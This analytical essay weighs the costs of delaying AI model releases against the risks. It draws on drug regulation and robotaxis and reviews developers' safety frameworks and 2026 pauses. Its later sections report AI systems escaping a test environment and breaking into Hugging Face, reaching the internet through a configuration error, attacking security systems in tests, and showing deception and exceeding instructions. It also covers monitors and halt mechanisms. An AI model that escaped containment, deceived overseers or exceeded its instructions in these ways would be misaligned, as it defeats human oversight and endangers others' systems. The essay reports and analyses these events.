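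The assumptions do much of the work here. If a car is already safer than the driver it replaces and keeps improving, waiting can hardly save lives in the long run. The model is more useful for estimating how much waiting costs than for deciding whether to wait. It also takes for granted that somebody knows the car is 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliable their cars are. That could take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. (Kalra's spouse was a co-founder of Nuro, a driverless-car company. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the research.)

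Kalra thought the best time to release the cars was probably between the two scenarios, rather than as soon as they were slightly better than people, because one bad crash could turn the public against them and halt the industry. Something similar happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

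Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had a far better record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The reduction in serious crashes has held steady as the fleet has grown. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer such crashes.

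Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it must report its crashes to the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explain that the company's researchers made the comparison fair by using police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same types of vehicle, road and place. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, also found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

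The record has gaps. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and its current cities get little snow. The company also says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so even having none could be partly luck. Much less is known about other companies. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out that federal crash reports don't include the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

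Waymo's success doesn't settle whether regulators should have allowed cars that were only 10% safer, because its cars are much safer than that. The company achieved this through a restricted release, with a small fleet in a few cities, which slowed its growth. When its cars were driving four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, but they covered only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

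### Do these results apply to AI?

The most obvious difference is that a mistake with an AI model could do far more harm. A bad drug injures the people who take it and sometimes their children, and faulty driving software can kill only people its cars can reach. An AI model that helped someone start a pandemic could kill people who had never heard of it. Drug accidents are also common enough to count, which is how Philipson and colleagues could estimate an upper limit on the harm from approving drugs faster. Nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened. Even 100 releases without one would be weak evidence of safety, because if each release carried a 1% risk, as in the earlier example, there would still be a 37% chance of such a run.

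The comparison works better for recalls, at least while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The FDA can take a drug off the market, Waymo can park its cars, and a developer can switch off its model. But someone has to notice the harm first, and thalidomide was on sale for four years before doctors identified it as the cause of birth defects. A user can also learn from a model in one afternoon how to make a weapon, and will still know how after the developer switches the model off.

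Drug regulators have a further advantage because a trial measures a drug's benefit before it goes on sale, so the FDA has a fair idea of what patients will lose if it rejects the drug. Driverless cars are harder to assess in advance, although everyone agrees that the aim is fewer crashes. A general-purpose AI model has no single aim, and people will use it in ways its developer never considered. Tests before release can measure how well it answers biology questions, but not how many patients will live longer as a result. For AI, b therefore has to be a forecast, and the people selling the model often have the most information for making it.

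AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to release the models they sell. Peltzman studied a regulator with nothing to sell, so his results are poor evidence that AI developers are also too cautious. Waymo is a closer match because it decides whether its own new software is ready. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the car is safe enough to drive. Waymo's record suggests that a company can judge its own product well, at least when mistakes are easy to see. Robotaxi crashes are public and easily traced to the company, but an AI developer may never find out that its model helped someone commit a crime.

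## Do developers' safety frameworks count the cost of not deploying?

Most AI developers' safety frameworks deal only with the left side of the break-even condition. They set out how dangerous a model may be and how much of the danger its safeguards must remove. Few account for what people lose while the model stays unreleased.

Anthropic is the main exception. Since February 2026, its policy has required it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It has done so twice, and both times concluded that they do. But the benefits it listed come from having Anthropic among the leading AI companies, and whether that is good for the world is a separate question from whether to release a particular model now or in three months.

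### Four ways of treating benefits

Under some frameworks, a model's benefits play no part in the decision to release it. In the framework that xAI published in August 2025, the main test for misuse is whether a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it is supposed to refuse. A model that answers 1 in 10 fails, even if it is the best tool available for designing vaccines.

Google DeepMind and Meta both name benefits as an aim. When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it acknowledged that safeguards can slow innovation and keep useful abilities from people, and it called for a balance. But it would release a dangerous model only if a committee accepted the argument that the model was safe enough. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta explained that it considers benefits so that it can choose safeguards that reduce the danger without making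 the model useless. This resembles Graham and Wiener's search for "risk-superior" options. But if no safeguard reduces the risk enough, Meta's rule is to withhold the model however useful it is.

Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI use marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what already exists. Amazon's 2025 threshold for biological weapons counts only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools. Microsoft's 2025 framework also compares a model with what people can already use, including models whose weights anyone can download.

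OpenAI has the most detailed clause. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with a highly dangerous ability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 adds a step for accepting risk. People presumably accept a risk for some benefit, so the benefits lost by waiting could influence that decision even if nobody estimates them.

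| Treatment of benefits | Developer | Main test for release |
|---|---|---|
| No place in the test | xAI | The model answers few enough forbidden requests |
| Named as an aim | Google DeepMind, Meta | Safeguards make the risk low enough |
| Admitted indirectly, through marginal risk | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safeguards are sufficient, given what people can already get elsewhere |
| Judgement required | Anthropic | Executives approve the risk assessment, which must explain whether benefits justify the risks |

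A marginal-risk clause changes only the estimate of how much harm a delay prevents, which is one side of the break-even condition. It leaves out the benefits lost to the delay, so it doesn't help the case for releasing a model that is both more dangerous and more useful than its rivals. If releasing a model would cause an expected 10 extra deaths and save 1,000 lives, the clause would count only the deaths.

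Outside graders give developers little reason to fill this gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them. Under the criterion closest to benefits, a company that tolerates more risk than other industries do should justify the difference, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. A company earns no credit for working out what the public would lose from a delay.

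### How Anthropic came to weigh benefits

Anthropic's policies, from the first in 2023 through May 2025, set an absolute limit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". A model's usefulness did not affect whether the risk was acceptable. In principle the commitment held whatever other companies did, although Anthropic reserved the right to revise it if its rivals made no similar effort.

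The downsides of caution did influence these early versions indirectly, through changes to the tests and the required safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists several such changes. In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a broader judgement, partly because they might prove "overly conservative". It doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because its teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. If a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and operate alone, the company would now run further tests instead of immediately requiring stronger safeguards.

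In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help by bypassing a public model's safeguards. All these changes made the company's precautions less burdensome. It justified them by arguing that the danger was smaller than it had thought or that its tests would improve, and didn't mention anyone who was going without a model.

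Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed Anthropic's stated goal to ensuring that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The company gave competition as its reason for the rewrite, and it now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it only recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, and version 3.4 was still in force in early December.

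Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a risk-benefit determination, in which the company explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. Anthropic doesn't have to estimate the benefits in lives, money or any other unit, or say which alternative it is comparing release with, such as a three-month delay or a restricted release. When it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but it doesn't have to make a new risk-benefit determination.

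A stricter procedure applies when Anthropic relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify its own. If it thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it defends going ahead partly on the ground that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must add four things to the report:

- a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of its competitors
- an explanation of how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
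- an analysis of the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- an account of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the argument from rivals plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose the board. An argument that plays only a minor role therefore requires the extra analysis but not the extra approval.

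It makes sense to demand more analysis of benefits when the risks are high, since a nearly harmless model needs little justification. But the policy's only examples of what the analysis should include are the company's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and public policy. Benefits to the patients, scientists and firms who would use the model might fit under "mission", though the policy doesn't require anyone to estimate them.

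Benefits are hardest to separate from dangers at Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it can do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic also worries that rapid automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons could upset the balance of power between countries. Developers can try to filter out dangerous requests about biological weapons and let the rest through, but filtering helps less when the danger is the speed of research, because the same speed could bring new medicines and cheap energy sooner. A delay at this threshold could therefore forgo more benefit than a delay at any other.

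The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has mixed views on version 3. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it welcomes the Risk Reports because they make Anthropic more transparent, though most of the information still comes from Anthropic. On balance, the institute would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make promises it won't keep. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

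That worry applies especially to benefits. An absolute limit is crude, but outsiders who can see the test results can tell when a company breaks it. Requiring the benefits to exceed the costs is a better goal in theory, but a company can almost always claim to have met it.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes two situations in which the company commits to delaying. Both involve a model that the policy calls "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the threshold for automated research.

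In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

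A third commitment doesn't require a delay. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. The rule includes Anthropic's cost of building the safeguard but not the public's loss from a later release.

The break-even condition explains much of this design. When Anthropic is well ahead, no rival can supply the same dangerous ability, so a delay removes a large share of the risk. When all the leading companies are careful, a delay is unlikely to hand the lead to a reckless one, so C is small. The appendix leaves out b, which could be very large when Anthropic is well ahead, because the people who would have used its model have no equivalent to turn to. A company that counted those people might still decide to wait, but it would want to know how much each extra month reduced the risk.

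The length of the delay in the first situation depends on how far behind the rivals are. If they are six months behind, Anthropic can wait up to about six months before the commitment lapses, and if they are two years behind, it might have to wait two years. Neither period is necessarily related to how long the safety work takes or how many people are waiting for the model.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It amended the text in April 2026 to clarify that it may pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it.

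### The first determination: February 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. The company rated the first three risks as very low and the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

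Those things fall into three groups. The first is extra effort on especially useful applications. For instance, Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75% and builds tools that connect Claude to the scientific literature. More than 10,000 scientists had used such tools in the previous 28 days.

The second group consists of safety practices that other developers can copy. Anthropic argues that it must be a leading company to learn how to make such practices cheap enough for a competitive business. Its examples include training models to follow written principles and filtering out weapons requests.

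The third is informing the public and governments. The company publishes tests of its models' dangerous abilities and data on how AI affects jobs, and it has advised policymakers on export controls and California AI laws. It believes people take its advice more seriously because it builds some of the most capable models.

For all three groups, Anthropic tried to count only the difference it makes beyond what the industry would do without it. This is the right principle, and b in the break-even condition is defined the same way. But the company didn't estimate that difference for hospitals or anyone else. The figure of 10,000 scientists shows that people use the tools, not how much slower their work would have been without them.

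The list also leaves out people who are already denied Claude's help. Anthropic's biological filters block some legitimate research, and the benefits section includes scientists who use Claude but not those the filters turn away. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it is considering the costs and benefits to society of different safeguards against new biological weapons. That work could eventually produce an estimate of what society loses when safeguards block legitimate uses.

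The comparison behind the determination is also unusual. Anthropic asked what the world would lose if it were no longer a leading AI company, and its answer was an opportunity that was hard to win and would be hard to replicate. That may well be right, but Anthropic probably wouldn't lose its position by delaying one model for three months, so it would keep most of the benefits on its list whether or not it waited. The losses during those three months would fall on the model's users, who hardly figure in the determination.

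A café would be making a similar argument if it cited its value to the neighbourhood as a reason to stay open through a gas leak. Closing for the afternoon may still be right even if the neighbourhood is better off with the café.

The largest effect may be one that Anthropic declined to count as either a harm or a benefit. By building powerful models, it probably speeds up other developers, who can learn from its products, imitate its methods and use its success to attract investors. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to write laws. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian countries, and bring advanced AI before computer chips are so plentiful that progress becomes even more abrupt. Anthropic said that it couldn't tell whether speeding up AI was good or bad overall, and treated the question as a caveat to its finding that the risks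 were low. For someone waiting for a cure, however, the speed of the whole field may matter more than anything else on the list.

The company acknowledged that its account of the benefits was brief. It expected that section to carry more weight if the risks rose.

### The second determination: August 2026

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure, that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been switched off for a group of contractors for eleven months. In the break-even condition, a mistake like this means the safeguards removed less of the risk than the company had assumed.

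Anthropic nevertheless reached the same conclusion about benefits. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company still considered the cost-benefit test passed but thought this could change as its systems became more capable.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), summarises what Anthropic counted this time as its benefits to the world. The list includes its support for safety laws, its refusal to let customers use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, its research on the character and welfare of its models, and its work on job losses. Anthropic also counted its decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and withhold it from the public for an extended period. It thus treated a delay as a benefit. The delay may have done a great deal of good, but people outside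 the selected organisations also lost out, and nothing in Mowshowitz's summary suggests that Anthropic subtracted their loss.

Anthropic was more willing to put numbers on the risks. According to Mowshowitz, it considered groups with enough money and expertise to try to develop a new biological weapon. It put the chance that any one group would try, and the chance that an attempt would succeed, at 1% to 10% each. If an attempt succeeded, it put the chance that someone would use the weapon or release it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of use or release between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

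Mowshowitz thinks that several of these figures are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, since accidents of that kind have happened before. But even if the range is right, it is too wide to settle whether to delay a model. Suppose that such a weapon would kill 100 million people, that releasing a model raises the chance of an attack by a tenth, and that three months of work on safeguards would remove half of that increase. Suppose also that the model stays in use for a year. These four numbers are invented. Anthropic's highest estimate is a 0.2% chance per year, so the delay would prevent

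0.002 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths.

If the delay adds no harm of its own, it is worthwhile unless the model would have saved more than about 3,300 lives a month. At the lowest estimate, which is 400 times smaller, the delay prevents only 25 expected deaths, and it is a mistake if the model would have saved more than about eight lives a month. A determination without an estimate of benefits leaves out whether the model would save closer to eight lives a month or closer to 3,300. A finding that the risk is "low" can't replace that estimate, because even a low risk may justify a short delay if very little is lost by waiting.

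The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported came three and a half months after the second determination. The two decisions are compatible, because a company can believe that its work as a whole does more good than harm and also that its next model should wait. The determination therefore offers little guidance on when to release a model.

### Who checks the benefits?

Mowshowitz has a simpler objection to Anthropic's conclusion: "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." A company that found its own work harmful on balance would have to stop doing it. He sees arguments on both sides and doesn't claim that the conclusion is wrong. He thinks much depends on how Anthropic behaves in future, and he praises the company for disclosing so many of its own mistakes.

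The objection would matter less if outsiders examined the benefits as closely as they examine the risks. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's judgement there rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Outsiders can find such weaknesses when a company explains how it reached a conclusion. A reviewer of the benefits would have less to examine, because Anthropic gave examples of them without adding them up.

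Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The reviewers must consider whether the reasoning is rigorous and recommend ways to reduce the risks further. They could criticise the company's account of the benefits as part of judging its reasoning, but the policy doesn't require them to consider whether the public loses more from a safeguard than it gains, or whether a shorter delay would have been enough.

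Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also has doubts about weighing benefits against risks. He writes that people used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if the odds were fixed. He thought this was wrong because developers can change the odds by how they train, test and release their models. In the break-even condition, his point concerns r, the share of the risk that a delay removes. That is a good reason to compare several options, such as releasing now, releasing to a few hospitals first, or waiting three months for better filters. The comparison still requires an estimate of what the people who have to wait would lose under each option.

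## What happened when developers withheld models or paused training?

In the year before Anthropic announced its pause in general releases, it and OpenAI held back several models, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training. Both companies explained in detail why they acted but published much less about what anyone lost by waiting.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text in fluent English. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it released only the smallest version. No AI developer had a safety framework at the time, and OpenAI relied on its own judgement. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, just under nine months after the announcement. Before the full release, a few universities studied the larger versions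 under agreements with the company.

OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the staged release had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. In August two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model, which took about $50,000 worth of computing to train, so OpenAI's decision to withhold the model for another two months can't have reduced the risk much. OpenAI published no estimate of what people lost during the nine months, but they probably lost little, since GPT-2's text often drifted off topic and the model had few practical uses.

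### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model to the public. In the system card, its report on testing the model, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large increase in capabilities. The main concern was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to let them repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

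Anthropic wrote in the system card that the decision did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That makes sense, because a criminal using Claude to break into a bank fits none of the four threats in Anthropic's February risk report. Acting outside the policy let Anthropic respond to a danger that its thresholds had missed, but outsiders had no rule for predicting when it would do so again.

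The policy required Anthropic to publish an analysis of the new model's risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on a rationalist forum, argues that the company did not publish one when required. On launch day the company published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers only the risk that the model might do serious harm on its own initiative. Anthropic rated this risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and security, and thought the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

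Anthropic's staff had the model before anyone else and used it heavily, including for coding and for training other models. Because so few outsiders had access, Anthropic's assessment left out the risk of the model misbehaving when customers used it, but the risk of it misbehaving inside the company remained.

### What the Glasswing partners found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and could confirm repairs for only 97, about 6%. At that pace the maintainers would need roughly two more years to fix the rest. The true pace was probably faster, because many of the reports must have been recent and the count may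 leave out repairs that partners made to their own products.

Anthropic acknowledged that people now struggled to verify, disclose and repair flaws as quickly as they were found. When it expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few of the flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos prevented little harm and did little to hinder defenders, since attackers and defenders could both use other models.

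VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates do not show when each flaw became public. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

Speed matters here because a flaw that someone has found but not repaired is as useful to an attacker as before. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI suspected that it also had a model that could break into well-protected systems unaided. The partners' head start over other users of advanced AI was therefore probably short, and its value depends on how much software they repaired in that time. The number of flaws they found says little about it. (Whether everyone would have been safer if Anthropic had released Mythos sooner is a separate dispute.)

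### How the wait for Mythos ended

Anthropic later released a new, stronger model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 is for general use, with extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, available only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing. Fable 5 gave most people access to the new model, but biologists and security researchers outside the trusted group still lacked the abilities they might have wanted most.

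Anthropic reported how many flaws its partners had found, but it does not appear to have estimated what everyone else lost while the model was withheld. Some evidence suggests that the loss was larger than usual. The company considered the gap between Mythos Preview and the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be wider than the gap between earlier releases. When Fable 5 came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it the best model available to the public and described "a step change" in how much it could help with tasks such as checking drafts. One writer's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that the public had gone without a substantially more useful model.

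### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately paused any research run in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume.

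OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold for longer. That run was still paused when OpenAI made the pause public on 18 August, and it restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI paused because of the break-in, not because a model had reached a capability threshold. It concluded that it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework, which had not prevented the incident. Before July it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, so some training and testing with tools had gone unmonitored. It now required monitoring for all such work on its more capable models. Staff could still use the models for work that met the new security rules, and research on safety and alignment (making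 models behave as intended) would move to the new systems first.

The new monitors examine a model's internal activity, its actions and its written reasoning. Fortune (2026) notes that, according to research by Anthropic and others, written reasoning does not always reveal a model's real motives or goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

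### The Astra slowdown

While OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in, it tested a new model, Astra, which had not been involved. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

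In Astra's case, a threshold did require a delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* normally calls for safeguards before release, but at the Critical level it also calls for them during development, whatever the company plans to do with the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview for a similar reason, but it kept using the model heavily.

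OpenAI acted before it was sure, risking a false alarm, but further tests confirmed its suspicion. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra discovered and used two unreported flaws. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. On 1 September, OpenAI rated a model as Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

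On the same day, OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, compared with none for Astra.

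These figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much safer Astra became during the delay. OpenAI did not publish Astra's own results from early August, which would be needed to measure that. Some of the improvement came from research that had been under way for much longer, and OpenAI might have had most of it without the slowdown. The security and monitoring work is easier to credit to the delay, because OpenAI did it during those weeks and kept some training on hold until it was finished.

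OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The release came 27 days after the company's warning, so the threshold can't have delayed it by longer than that, although the earlier pause in training may have delayed it further. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

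OpenAI was fairly open about how the slowdown affected its own work. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. It does not intend to charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI gave no figure for what scientists, firms or security teams lost while they waited for Astra. It did warn that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

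Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause in August, saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later it paused its own general releases, although that decision did not cover training.

### A second training pause

In September OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The model reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company used the 11 days to investigate and close the gap.

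As in July, the problem was in OpenAI's own research systems, and no model had crossed a new threshold. The pause applied to work inside the company, so it delayed future models for the public but left existing ones available. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. It did not say how much ground it had lost, or how the 11 days had affected anyone else.

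Critics such as Barnett have warned that short pauses can turn into long ones. Neither of OpenAI's pauses did, except that its largest run had to wait longer to restart. But the second pause began only 23 days after that run restarted, so the first had not removed the need for another. Estimates of a short pause's downsides should include both the chance that it will overrun and the chance that another will follow.

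Future pauses may be more frequent and much shorter. Since August, OpenAI has expected staff to stop a run if a serious alarm goes off and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. By November it also had a system that stops work automatically if a research model reaches the internet, and another that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Stopping one run for an afternoon deprives the public of almost nothing. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured documents justifying the safety of their training before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

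### The model OpenAI shelved

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet only four weeks earlier, so good behaviour in one version evidently did not guarantee it in the next.

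OpenAI's reasons were about the model's behavior rather than a new dangerous ability. A capability threshold may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI holds models with critical hacking skills to "a very high standard for alignment". A tendency to exceed instructions is more worrying in a model that can break into well-protected computers.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after it would have launched the shelved model in October. In the meantime, people could still use an advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI also released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

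OpenAI published no estimate of what people lost by going without GPT-6.1 Astra, but the performance of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gives some indication. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis found the successor no better at coding than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported gains on other tests, including nine percentage points on a set of scientific tasks, and cut its main prices by 20%. Keverenge adds that some early testers complained of confusing answers and tasks that the model abandoned too soon, though OpenAI thought these testers might have missed last-minute improvements. If the shelved model was no better than the one that replaced it, programmers lost very little by waiting, and scientists may have lost somewhat more.

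OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra from the public because the model behaved badly in tests. It released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, because it judged the safeguards sufficient, even though the risk ratings were no lower. OpenAI again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and rated it High, the level below Critical, for its ability to help improve AI systems.

### How long, how often and at what cost

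| Case | What triggered it | Did a capability threshold require it? | How long it lasted | Who kept access | Published estimate of what the public lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news and spam | No, there were no frameworks | Just under nine months | Research partners; the public had smaller versions | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | No | More than six weeks; the public later got Fable 5 | Anthropic's staff and selected partners | None known |
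| OpenAI's first training pause, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | No | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Staff whose work met new security rules | None |
| Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes | Up to 27 days | Staff whose work met new security rules | None |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | No | 11 days | The public kept existing models | None known |
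| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding instructions in tests | Not directly | Never released; a successor came 17 to 47 days after the planned date | The public kept GPT-6 Astra | None known |

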